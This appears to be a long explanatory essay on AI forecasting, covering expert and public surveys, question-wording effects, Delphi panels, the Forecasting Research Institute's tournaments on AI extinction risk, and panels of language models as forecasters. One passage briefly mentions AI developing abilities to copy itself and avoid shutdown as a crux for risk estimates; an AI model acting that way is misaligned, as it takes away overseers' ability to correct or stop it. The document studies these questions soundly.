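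However, a belief can be right even if a group was selected for holding it. Some people joined the field because the evidence persuaded them, and a sceptic who found the evidence weak may never have examined it closely. Being in the field also does not commit anyone to a particular date. thezvi, who writes for much the same readers, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting.

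Commercial interest is a poor explanation for the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that sells no AI. It is more natural to suspect Anthropic's staff of it. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* notes that Anthropic sells its Claude models in a market where companies' values depend on expectations of future AI. But staff who wanted to promote the product could also have exaggerated what it does now, and they did not. About a quarter of each group thought that current AI could design, conduct and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Most staff also expected US unemployment to exceed 12 per cent by 2030, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, and that forecast is unlikely to help sell AI.

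The groups disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Nine in ten staff expected AI to carry out such a study by 2027, compared with 38 per cent of US adults. Depending on the task, between 19 and 40 per cent of the public thought AI would never manage it, while at most 2 per cent of staff did.

Anthropic's staff often try models before release, so they may judge today's public systems as everyone else does and still know more about next year's. TecnoAndroid is therefore wrong to argue that staff relying on privileged access should also have rated present AI more highly. Knowledge from early access would mainly affect near-term forecasts, where the gap is large, and would help less with forecasts for 2030.

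Experience of using AI seems to explain some, but not most, of the gap between the forecasts of Anthropic's staff and those of US workers. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that US workers expected AI to be able to do 28 per cent of their own work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75 per cent. The figure was 33 per cent for US workers in computing, engineering and science, and 40 per cent for those in this group who used AI regularly. Technical workers who regularly use AI were therefore only 12 points above US workers overall, out of a gap of 47. Part of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in how much of their work AI will be able to do, since Anthropic's work is mostly done on computers and its staff have large budgets for AI. People who expect AI to improve quickly are also more likely to apply to Anthropic, and the survey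 cannot distinguish what staff believed when they joined from what they learned there.

In the first three survey waves of its panel, the Forecasting Research Institute made 408 comparisons between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists, and found 32 statistically significant differences. Chance alone would produce about 20, so the groups differed little, if at all. This counts against both commercial interest and inside knowledge as general explanations, though only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked at one of five leading AI companies.

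For forecasts of a year or two, the recent record suggests that company leaders' higher estimates are more likely to reflect better information than exaggeration. Todd found that the public and superforecasters guessed much too low, while company leaders guessed only slightly too high. But outsiders cannot easily check the newest inside information. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic preparing their November report, but Anthropic considered the most important evidence proprietary and redacted it, Mother Jones reports. Anyone who adopts the AI Futures Project's dates is partly trusting figures that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

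### Wording in the AI researcher surveys

The best-known evidence on wording comes from surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The forecast dates are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, for example, respondents thought AI was 27 years from solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and it took about three. The surveys are still useful as experiments because the organisers randomly varied the wording.

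*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Half estimated the probability that AI would reach a milestone within 10, 20 or 50 years, and the other half estimated how many years it would take for that probability to reach 10, 50 or 90 per cent. Both formats ask for points on the same curve of probability over time, so a person with settled beliefs should give equivalent answers to either.

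Researchers' forecasts of when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers depended on the question format. Those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities reached a 50 per cent chance 34 years after 2023, in 2057. Those who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years reached it after 17 years, in 2040. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, giving the two formats equal weight, which produced the widely quoted date of 2047. They don't know which format is more accurate, so the equal weighting is a compromise and doesn't correct for bias in either format.

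One possible reason is that most researchers don't have a complete probability curve in mind, so they build one from the numbers they are shown. A list that runs to 50 years may make a distant date seem normal. The 17-year difference between formats is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Each survey used both formats, so wording alone does not explain that shift. But comparing surveys that used different formats could create or hide a change of that size.

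The gap between the 50 per cent dates for "all tasks" (2047) and "all occupations" (2116) is larger still. Even the dates for a 10 per cent chance, 2027 and 2037, are ten years apart. The dates are in the wrong order, even allowing for the different definitions. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. At least one of the forecasts must be wrong. The surveys of 2016 and 2022 also had gaps of more than 60 years.

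Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations:

- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before the question about all occupations, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation likely to be among the last. Thinking of hard cases may have pushed their dates back.
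- Some may have taken occupations, but not tasks, to include physical work.
- Some may have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions specified feasibility.

Getting a single date from these surveys requires choosing a wording, and that choice affects the date more than most changes in who answered. Expanding the survey from two publication venues to six made no notable difference. Respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than the others, so raising their share of the sample by ten percentage points would make the average date only about a year earlier.

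### A question about what the panel will say

The wording of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel led to a dispute in late 2025. In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They then forecast what percentage of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, at the end of 2030, as the closest match to the world. The average forecast was 23 per cent, which the institute reported as the chance the average expert gave to the rapid scenario being the closest match.

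Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the EA Forum, spotted the discrepancy. The blogger titotal, in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, then showed how far the answers could diverge. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance. The panelist also thinks that the panel would choose "rapid" 90 per cent of the time if progress had been rapid, and 20 per cent of the time if it had not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

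0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

Even if the panel were equally likely to err in either direction, with a 10 per cent chance of each mistake, the answer would be 28 per cent instead of 23.

A percentage of panelists is a different quantity. Suppose 90 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 20 per cent would choose it otherwise. The average share is again 36 per cent, which is the best answer if the forecast is scored by squared error, as it was here. If it were scored by absolute error, the best answer would be the median share, 20 per cent, because rapid progress probably won't happen.

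On the same assumptions, a panelist who followed the instructions exactly and answered 23 per cent, the published figure, would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4 per cent chance, since 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.2 is about 0.23. A panelist who misread the question as asking for the probability of rapid progress would mean 23 per cent. titotal thinks many did misread it, because the scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted doing so. The published average therefore mixes answers to different questions in unknown proportions.

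The institute corrected the report, which now describes the 23 per cent as the share of panelists expected to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question itself, arguing that forecasts need outcomes that someone can score. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger of the institute added that a stubborn panelist who would call any outcome "rapid" can still usefully predict what others will say. He also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, which each rested on several pieces of evidence.

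These are good reasons to include a question about the panel's votes, but not to use it alone. A panelist who answers 50 per cent might think rapid progress has even odds and trust the panel to recognise it, or might expect the panel to vote at random whatever happens. titotal recommends first asking for each person's own probability, then adding questions about the panel that the institute can score. The AGI question also depends on a vote, but panelists gave the probability that a majority would agree, so their answers differ from their own views of AI only if they doubt the panel's judgement.

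Bouchard also objected that the scenarios themselves pushed answers towards faster progress. The slow scenario already included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and the panel had no option for less progress than that. The institute replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" covered anything slower. The objection is now weaker for research, because the slow scenario had AI rarely solving difficult problems by 2030, and AI passed that point in 2026. But offering three options can still make the middle one seem normal, and the average expert expected about half the panel to choose it.

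### Misjudging one's own group

A forecast of what colleagues will say is only as good as the forecaster's knowledge of their views. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, tested that knowledge in a survey of 67 experts in early 2025. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. Participants estimated the chance that one would exist by 2040, then guessed the median answer of other experts in their own group:

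| Group | Average guess | Actual median |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts (18) | 32% | 50% |
| Digital-minds researchers (18) | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics (20) | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters (7) | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise (4) | 32% | 31.5% |

AI research and policy experts underestimated their group's median by 18 percentage points, an error unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The digital-minds researchers' smaller error could easily be due to chance. Forecasters instead guessed about twice their group's actual median, but there were only seven of them.

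Caviola and Saad suggest social or professional pressure may discourage people from stating short timelines, so that others think such views are rarer than they are. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Suppose ten experts privately give short timelines probabilities of 10, 20, 30, 40, 40, 60, 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent, with a median of 50. They all believe the typical view is 30 per cent, and anyone more than 20 points above that keeps quiet for fear of seeming extreme. Only the five with the lowest estimates speak, and their median is 30. This appears to confirm everyone's mistaken belief about the group, so the other five stay silent.

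New evidence might not break this pattern. If every private estimate rose by 10 points, the public estimates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 40 would become 20, 30, 40, 50 and 50. All five people would still be close enough to the supposed norm to speak. The public median would rise to 40, but the private median would be 60, so the public consensus would shift with the evidence and still be 20 points too cautious. The confidential 2018 talk on short AGI timelines suggests that such silence can occur.

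Selective response would produce the same error even if no one kept quiet about their views. If experts who take digital minds seriously were more likely to answer the survey, the respondents' median could be 50 per cent while the wider profession's was 32 per cent. The participants would then have judged their profession correctly, and their only mistake would be failing to allow for who replied. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. One participant predicted high answers from digital-minds experts for this reason.

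A larger and more representative survey of AI researchers, cited in the digital-minds survey's report, suggests selective response. The researchers' median date for a 50 per cent chance of AI with subjective experience was 2050, ten years later than the AI research and policy group's answers imply. The definitions differ somewhat, but the digital-minds survey counted only systems with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, which should have made its dates later.

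A simpler possible explanation is that participants knew little about their own group and guessed what experts in general would say. Four of the five groups guessed between 30 and 34 per cent, while their actual medians ranged from 15 to 50. This would explain why forecasters guessed too high and AI experts too low, whereas social pressure against short timelines cannot explain both by itself.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking a random sample of a profession to answer anonymously and following up until nearly everyone replies. If the median were close to the members' guesses, selective response would be the likely cause of the original error. If it were well above them, researchers could ask a second random sample to answer under their own names. Lower answers from that group would suggest that people hold back in public.

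## What structured discussion has done to AI forecasts

Structured discussion is meant to let forecasters share their reasons and correct one another's mistakes without deferring to whoever is best known, as can happen when they talk freely. The organisers control what participants see and when, and collect estimates before and after the discussion. In the 1960s, a RAND panel moved closer to agreement on a date for machine intelligence, but that date was decades too early. In the 2020s, superforecasters and experts argued for weeks or months about the risk from AI and barely changed each other's views.

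### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method to collect expert opinion without a meeting. In an influential early study, Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, asked six panels about the next 50 years of science, population, automation, space, war and weapons. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it. The panels received four questionnaires, about two months apart. For the science panel, the rounds went as follows:

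1. Panelists proposed inventions and discoveries that the world needed and that seemed feasible within 50 years.
2. They spread their probability for each one over a series of periods. From this, the organisers worked out the year by which each panelist gave it an even chance.
3. The organisers reported where the panel largely agreed and asked people with very different dates to explain them.
4. The organisers passed on the majority's view with the minority's reasons, and panelists gave their final dates.

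Anonymity makes it harder to follow a prominent colleague and easier to change one's mind without losing face. Written feedback can show people what they overlooked without giving the best speaker an advantage. Repeated rounds let them revise their forecasts in response to what they have read.

Panelists' answers usually converge over repeated rounds. When Gordon and Helmer asked a question more than once, the range covering the middle half of the answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that most of the narrowing happens between the first and second rounds, and that accuracy rises with repetition on questions whose answers researchers can check.

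The main objection is that participants' estimates may converge because of conformity. *Delphi Critique*, a book-length evaluation of the Delphi method, discusses this under the heading "Specious Consensus", but it relies on illustrative examples and does not systematically compare Delphi with rival techniques. Gordon and Helmer conceded that feedback exerts "anonymous social pressure", but thought this pressure was milder than in a meeting.

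The amount of convergence cannot show whether panelists learned from the discussion or simply conformed. If every panelist had moved three-eighths of the way to the median without learning anything, the range would also have shrunk to five-eighths of its original width, and the median would not have changed. Some of the convergence may also have come from changes between rounds, when the organisers reworded some questions, dropped others on which panelists disagreed widely, and the panels' membership changed. A better test would show some panels a false median. If they moved towards it as readily as other panels moved towards the real one, they would be conforming.

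### What the 1964 panel expected of machines

One of the automation panel's first items was that computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth. The organisers replaced this with a more precise milestone, a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. In the third round, the median date was 1995 and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. For the fourth round, the organisers explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the middle half narrowed to 1984–2000.

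AI came close to this standard in the mid-2020s. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues gave early multimodal models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, parts of a standard adult intelligence test. Several got the maximum score of 150 on working memory, but all except one scored below the first percentile on visual reasoning. By April 2026 the website TrackingAI listed GPT-5.4 Pro at 150 on the Mensa Norway test, according to CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test*. That is still not above 150, and the model may have seen the questions in training because the test is public. Even on a generous reading, the panel's median was about 35 years too early.

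The last round moved this forecast's median five years further from the truth and left the mid-2020s far outside the middle half of the answers. Conformity is one possible reason, but the clarification also made the milestone sound easier, which alone could have led panelists to give earlier dates. Panels returned only about 15 questionnaires a round on average, so a few people could have shifted the range that much.

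Several of the study's other forecasts about automation were also too early. The automation panel expected machines to take over enough office and service work before 1980 to displace a quarter of the workforce. The study's picture of 1984 included automatic translating machines. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020) counts translation among the study's successes, but this assesses only whether it happened, regardless of when. The population panel, by contrast, forecast too little growth. It expected growth to fall below the historical trend and the world to have about 8 billion people in 2100, but there were already 7.8 billion in 2020.

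Later AI forecasting has borrowed from Delphi. Like Delphi, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used repeated rounds and written reasons, but it let participants argue with each other directly. Researchers have also tried using a Delphi panel of language models to estimate confidence in a safety case.

### The persuasion tournament

The 2022 tournament, whose forecasts of AI benchmarks proved too low, had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams. In the third stage they joined mixed teams, and in the fourth they also saw the work of another mixed team. The organisers offered rewards for accuracy, for writing reasons that persuaded others and for predicting other participants' forecasts.

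The two groups remained far apart on AI. The median expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds on the tournament's questions, despite the payments for persuasion.

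Participants who commented on the announcement gave practical reasons. One said they often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details of the question by then. Another doubted that comment threads could handle such complex topics and had wanted to set up calls. A third suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn. According to another commenter, 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could cause extinction.

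Estimates of such small probabilities can also depend heavily on how people express them. In a related survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because the experts had mostly thought about the topics before and the superforecasters were used to probabilities.

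### Paying people to predict each other

No one can score a forecast about 2100 in time to pay the forecaster. Reciprocal scoring therefore uses another group's answer in place of the actual outcome. Two groups consider the same question separately, and members earn more the closer their forecasts are to the other group's median. If they expect the other group to weigh the evidence carefully and report what it finds, their best strategy is to do the same.

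Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting another group's median, so it can reward a wrong answer. Suppose the public evidence suggests a 5 per cent risk, and one forecaster knows a further fact that would persuade anyone to say 20 per cent. If a quarter of the other group also knows it, that group's median will still be 5, so the forecaster scores best by answering 5. If three-quarters know it, the best answer is 20. Reciprocal scoring therefore penalises forecasters for using evidence that most of the other group lacks. Both groups could also score well by repeating a famous published estimate.

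In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This may mean that better judges of evidence see less risk, but it could also happen if people assume that others think much as they do. Suppose the median estimate is 1 per cent, and everyone guesses that it lies halfway between their own estimate and the real median. Someone whose own estimate is 1 per cent will guess the median exactly, while someone at 21 per cent will guess 11 per cent. The first person will look more perceptive even if the true risk is 21 per cent.

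The Forecasting Research Institute plans to explore whether skill at predicting other people's forecasts is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting. Forecasts that have already resolved offer a first test, but good results there would not rule out conformity on questions about 2100, because a shared mistake can't be detected until the outcomes are known.

### The adversarial collaboration

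In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. Unlike the tournament, this project included video calls. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

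Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited policymakers' and the public's attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. Events in the news also appear to have made Gordon and Helmer's earlier panel on war more optimistic over seven months.

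The concerned group's shift looks much larger partly because it is measured in percentage points. Its odds of catastrophe fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4 (a probability of 25% falling to 20%), while the sceptics' odds rose by a fifth, so the two changes were similar in proportion. At the end, the concerned group's odds were still about 200 times the sceptics'.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions usually answerable by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the disagreement between a typical pair of participants only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 per cent.

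Strong cruxes are hard to find because people who reason consistently cannot expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction. In an illustration from the institute, a concerned participant starts at 25 per cent and gives some event a 20 per cent chance. The participant would drop to 6.2 per cent if it happened and rise to 29.7 if it did not, which averages out at 25. Now add a sceptic who stays at 1 per cent either way and agrees that the event has a 20 per cent chance. The gap between them will be either 5.2 or 28.7 points, and its expected size is

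0.2 × 5.2 + 0.8 × 28.7 = 24

which is what it was at the start. Unless the answer could make the sceptic the more worried of the two, they can expect the gap to shrink only if they disagree about how likely the event is. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI had agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators, which may be why strong cruxes were scarce.

Another highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is probably because participants would take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of important new information. But it could also reflect deference to those peers.

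### Why the two sides stayed apart

Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation for the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed about much of the future. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. For at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance and the median concerned participant 40 per cent. The groups differed most about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

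Much of the disagreement seems to be about which evidence counts. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out others, as humans did with many large mammals. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

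A pilot survey that METR published with the institute in August 2025 found a similar divide. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up threefold by 2029. The experts' median was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8. On the assumption that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5 and 18 per cent. But the groups still disagreed widely about whether such a speed-up would lead to extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The samples were small, but the results suggest that the groups could agree on what a test of AI's abilities would mean for AI progress and still disagree about how that progress would affect the world.

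Weak incentives may also have contributed. Participants lose little by keeping a mistaken estimate for 2100, and no one could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction. Changing an estimate can also lower someone's standing among peers who share the original view. The pilot cannot separate this explanation from a disagreement about evidence, because its question about AI progress and its questions about extreme events all resolve soon. The groups still disagreed about the extreme events, which is some evidence that distant deadlines are not the whole explanation.

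Entrenched starting assumptions are harder to rule out. The sceptics named findings that would raise their estimates, which suggests they were not simply refusing to change their minds, but they may not raise those estimates if the findings appear. Most of the collaboration's questions resolve by 2030, when the institute can check whether people revise their estimates as they said they would.

A more favourable reading is that the participants kept to their own judgement instead of giving in to pressure. But members of each camp had similar backgrounds and assumptions, so the 22 people may amount to only a few independent opinions. Any combined figure would also depend heavily on the method. The simple average of the groups' final medians is about 10 per cent, while their geometric mean is about 1.5 per cent. Knowing why experts disagree may be more useful to decision-makers than a combined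 figure. Sarma and colleagues recommend establishing whether disputes concern facts, theoretical models or values, and the collaboration partly did this.

Discussion has worked better in geopolitical forecasting. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that forecasters randomly assigned to teams were more accurate than those who worked alone in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. Team members could share news and question one another's reasoning, and because most questions resolved within months, they could learn from their scores whose judgement to trust. Teamwork may well improve forecasts of next year's benchmark scores too. But a team that debates extinction by 2100 gets no such feedback, and its members already know most of the same facts, so they gain less from sharing information.

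## Panels of language models as forecasters and evaluators

Anyone can ask one language model the same question thirty times, or ask several companies' models, and combine the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 86 per cent of the winners of a bot forecasting tournament in autumn 2025 combined several forecasts. But a panel of models provides far fewer independent opinions than it has members. Most of a model's error on a question recurs each time it answers, and different companies' models make many of the same mistakes.

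### Copies of one model

A language model samples its answers from a probability distribution shaped by its training. Copies of the model given the same prompt sample from the same distribution, so their answers differ only by chance. If the distribution is centred on a wrong number, the average of many answers converges to that number.

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how strongly errors correlate between copies of the same model, using 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They scored answers by signed logarithmic error, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of +1 and one ten times too low has an error of −1. Across the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.95 for the ten small models tested. By the formula for correlated averages, five copies were equivalent to between 1.04 and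 1.32 independent estimators. The copies did not influence each other, and their errors were highly correlated because a model's error varied much more between questions than between repeated answers to one question.

A larger study by Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used 2.5 million answers from 15 models. The typical correlation within a model was 0.91, and averaging thirty copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7 per cent. If each copy had been equally likely to err in either direction on every question, averaging would have reduced the error by 74 to 79 per cent. Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's answers more varied, changed the error of the average by only about 1 per cent.

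Voting has a similar limit, because the vote converges on the model's most common answer, even when that answer is wrong. In the earlier study, a single copy solved 34 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems on average, and at least one of thirty copies found the right answer for 54 per cent of them. But increasing the number of voters from two to thirty raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Two models that reasoned before answering gained more from voting, 7.2 and 2.8 points across five benchmarks. The larger study switched off extended reasoning and tested no leading commercial models, so its figures may overstate the correlation for the best current systems.

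### Models from different companies

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and developers tune them with similar kinds of human feedback. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests both as causes of shared errors, along with similar architectures, but does not test the three causes separately.

In the larger Fermi study, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. Thirty different models with that correlation would be equivalent to 1.65 independent ones, while thirty copies of one model would be equivalent to 1.1. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 per cent compared with teams of copies, but the mixture did not reliably beat copies of the best one. In the earlier study, a mixture of five other models beat its best member.

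Wrong answer keys can make models' errors look more alike than they are. The key for one Fermi problem put the number of a person's ancestors at about 2 × 10⁹⁰. To remove suspect answers, Fortuna and Bertalanič dropped every question on which the models' median differed from the key by a factor of more than a thousand. The correlation between different models' average errors then fell from 0.63 to 0.41, but this filter would also remove mistakes the models really did share.

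Multiple-choice questions show shared mistakes more directly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that correlated errors also limit panels of models that evaluate other systems' work.

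The correlation of 0.77 between forecast errors in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* comes from 568 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability, and the error was that probability minus the outcome. This correlation can be high even when models share no misconception. If two models could not predict the outcomes and answered 50 per cent to every question, their errors would be perfectly correlated. Averaging their forecasts would still not improve accuracy, but the 0.77 does not show how much of the correlation comes from mistaken beliefs and how much from hard questions.

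### What discussion adds

Copies of one model agree more after discussion without becoming much more accurate, so their agreement afterwards is almost no evidence that the answer is right. In the larger Fermi study, groups of five copies saw each other's answers and revised twice. Their disagreement fell by 93 per cent, but the error they shared barely changed. Copies that revised alone, seeing only their own previous answers, gained at least as much accuracy and ended up disagreeing more.

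Communication layout matters more when errors can build up over many steps. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Parks and Alharthi (2026) had copies of one small model update a set of values 12 times. When the copies worked in a chain, each passing its result to the next, cumulative error was about 1.7 times as high as in layouts where four copies worked on each step and combined their results. Combining results can cancel random errors before they spread, but these layouts also used more computation.

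Discussion between different models has shown larger benefits. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* tested three small models from different companies: Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic), GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (Google). The procedure had three stages:

1. Each model answered alone and gave a short reason.
2. Groups of three exchanged brief messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree on an answer.
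3. Each model reread the conversation and gave a new answer of its own.

In one task, the models estimated the number of small disks in a jar from 14 photographs. The typical individual estimate was off by a factor of about 3.0. Averaging a group's three first estimates reduced the error to 2.8, and the group's agreed answer reduced it to 2.5. The models' final individual estimates were about as accurate as the agreed answers. Seeing the other models' numbers without discussing them also helped, but less.

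The models also rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Reviewers had selected half of them for oral presentation and rejected the rest. The ratings the models agreed on matched the reviewers' decisions better than the average of their first ratings did. This is weaker evidence of accuracy, because reviewers can be wrong and the models may have seen some of the papers in training.

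For the 2026 football World Cup, the models skipped the third stage and forecast 12 group winners and 32 knockout matches before each round, so they could not have memorised the results. Combining four groups' agreed forecasts was more accurate than averaging 12 independent forecasts on 31 of the 44 events. The agreed forecasts were also about as accurate as prices on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money, although the models' training data ended at least ten months before the tournament and they could not search for news. However, 44 events may be too few to detect a small advantage for the market.

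Groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing from discussion on the jars or on a sample of 20 papers. They had the same chance to reconsider as the mixed groups, so extra thinking alone probably does not explain the mixed groups' gains. But the mixed groups may not have pooled new information either. In all three tasks, one model's answers, averaged without discussion, beat the mixed groups' agreed answers, so a group could have improved just by giving its best member more weight.

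Gemini was the best model on the jars and the World Cup, and Claude was the best on the papers, so a mixed group is a reasonable choice when no one knows which model is best. When scores from similar past questions are available, relying on the strongest model in the panel could often give better results.

### Giving agents different evidence

Copies of one model can also bring different information to a discussion if each reads different documents. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, tested this on 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, each with up to 30 documents collected before the outcome. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini received the half of the documents most relevant to the question. Each copy also received a share of the rest that the others did not see. Each copy gave a probability with reasons, read the others' forecasts and reasons, and forecast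 again. The final average gave more weight to probabilities further from 50 per cent.

Li and colleagues' argument for splitting the evidence treats each agent's error as a mixture of an error from shared evidence, with weight w, and an error from private evidence, with weight 1 − w. If all these errors are independent, with variances σₛ² for shared evidence and σₚ² for private evidence, two agents' errors have a correlation of

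w²σₛ² / (w²σₛ² + (1 − w)²σₚ²)

With equal variances and w at one half, the correlation is 0.5, so three agents are worth 1.5 independent ones. If all the evidence is shared, they are worth only one. The formula leaves out errors that come from the model's training, so it gives a correlation of zero when no evidence is shared, even though copies of one model would still have many of these errors in common.

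The full system had a better Brier score than versions that changed one feature:

| Version | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.178 |
| Private documents allocated at random | 0.188 |
| All documents shared | 0.193 |
| A third round of forecasts | 0.196 |
| No discussion | 0.206 |
| Discussion of numbers without reasons | 0.211 |

A single model scored 0.201 and an ordinary debate 0.202. Exchanging reasons seems to matter most, since an agent cannot otherwise pass on what its private documents contain. The benefit of splitting the evidence is less certain. The full system averaged 0.189 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.009, so its lead of 0.015 over the version with shared documents could be partly luck.

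Splitting the evidence reduced herding only when the system allocated documents by relevance. With that allocation, discussion cut the variance between the agents' forecasts by 73 per cent, compared with 90 to 92 per cent when the agents shared all the documents or received private ones at random. The full system's forecasts were also more accurate, but preserving disagreement is useful only if the agents have good reasons to disagree.

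### Whether models' errors spread to people

If many forecasters consult the same few language models, the crowd's forecasts could take on the errors those models share. Theodor Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It compared the community's last forecast before that month with its first forecast from February 2023 onwards, then checked whether the forecast had moved towards the language models' answers.

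The community's forecast had moved towards the models' answer, with a correlation of 0.20, but it had also moved towards the correct outcomes, as forecasts should when news arrives. After allowing for this, Spiro found that the models had no significant effect on the community's forecast. When the models' answer was 10 percentage points above the community's, the estimated effect was 0.2 points, and the data were consistent with effects from −0.3 to 0.7 points.

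Spiro gives several reasons for caution. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, so they may defer to models less than other people do. The site also reports a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, which might not move if only a few people copied a model.

The timing is another weakness, because the models' answers came from 2025 versions that no one could have consulted in early 2023, when forecasters had had only a few months to start using ChatGPT. People also have more reason to consult models now. In Spiro's data, the community was far more accurate than the best model, with a Brier score of 0.084 compared with 0.161. On a different set of 464 Metaculus questions, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that the best models seemed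 to beat the crowd, but not a group of experts.

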